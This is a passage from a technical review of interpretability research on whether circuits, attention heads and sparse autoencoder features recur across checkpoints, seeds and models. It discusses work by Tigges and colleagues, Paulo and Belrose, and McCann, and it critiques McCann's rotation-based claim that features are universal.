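To check whether earlier checkpoints used the same steps, Tigges and colleagues disabled what one group of heads passed to the next and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling everything that could affect the next group. A high ratio means that the next group relied mainly on the first. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the last step. They did not change dramatically when individual heads gained or lost a role. Results were similar in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the larger ones, unlike Pythia-160M,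 also used duplicate-token heads in the first step.

At each checkpoint, however, the researchers worked out afresh which heads qualified for each role. The ratios could therefore stay high even if a different head was the name mover every time. They show that the types of head and the connections between them are stable, which is the usual standard for heads. The individual heads did change, and the usual standard for neurons would count that as instability. Even a single training run can therefore look stable or unstable depending on which standard a researcher applies.

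*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80% of universal neurons remain universal at later checkpoints. This doesn't show that neurons are steadier than heads, because the figure covers only neurons that already had close matches in other runs, and the large majority had none. A fairer comparison would follow every head and every neuron through the same run.

Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow several algorithms, and that all their models come from one family. There is good evidence that the algorithm persists for a simple task in Pythia models, but it would be risky to assume the same for complex reasoning in other models.

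### Would another unit recur better?

Neurons and heads may recur poorly because they are the wrong units to compare. If models store features as directions spread over many neurons, those directions might match between models even where neurons don't. Researchers look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which each learn a large dictionary of them.

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether such a dictionary is reproducible. They trained several dictionaries on the same language model, using the same text in the same order, and changed only the dictionary's random seed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstructed activation. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. A feature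 counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 30% of the features were shared for a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one of about 33,000 features trained on Pythia-160M. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

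The 30% is not comparable to the 1–5% for neurons, because Paulo and Belrose varied the dictionary's seed and kept the language model fixed. Their result doesn't show whether two separately trained models share features, but it does show why this would be hard to measure. If two dictionaries for one model share only 30% of their features, two identical models could appear to differ in 70% of theirs. A study of different models would therefore need at least two dictionaries per model, to separate differences between the models from differences between the dictionaries.

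The overlap also depends on how researchers build the dictionary. It fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. An older design, which penalises large activations instead of keeping a fixed number of them, gave more stable features. Earlier researchers had reported an overlap of over 90% with smaller dictionaries of that kind.

Starting dictionaries from the same seed can produce the opposite error. Other researchers had used a public collection of dictionaries to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned that every dictionary in it had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the matches depended on this.

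McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, avoided part of the problem by applying one dictionary to several models. McCann, an independent researcher, trained the dictionary on the residual stream of one Pythia-70M run and tested it on eight other seeds. Its explained variance was negative in most layers, which is worse than always guessing the average. McCann then fitted a single rotation between each pair of models, and explained variance rose to 0.85–0.99, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. The accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, concludes that separately trained models have the same features up to an unknown random rotation.

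The failure without a rotation is expected, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. De Varda and colleagues did find a slight advantage for the stream's native axes, but McCann's main tests of randomness would probably miss it. The rotations matched random rotations in their distance from the identity matrix and their spread of eigenvalues, but merely reordering the coordinates would give nearly the same values.

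The recovered reconstruction is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In a control on a tiny two-layer transformer, McCann's dictionary also reconstructed random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94–0.98. A dictionary can evidently score well on input that contains no features, as long as these two statistics match.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Dictionaries trained separately on different Pythia seeds had decoder vectors that matched with an average cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93 before any rotation was applied. If the models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the similarity of the best match among about 4,000 unrelated directions would typically be only about 0.16. Something other than shared features must have produced the close matches. The dictionaries may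 have started from the same random weights, as in the Gemma 2 case.

In the most direct test, McCann compared when each feature was active in the two models. Rotation raised the average correlation from less than 0.1 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. This is far more than the share of universal neurons, and it can't be due to different dictionaries, because McCann used the same one for both models. But the threshold for neurons applies after subtracting a baseline, and McCann didn't subtract one. Repeating the test with a rotation fitted to mismatched text would show how much of the agreement is due to chance.
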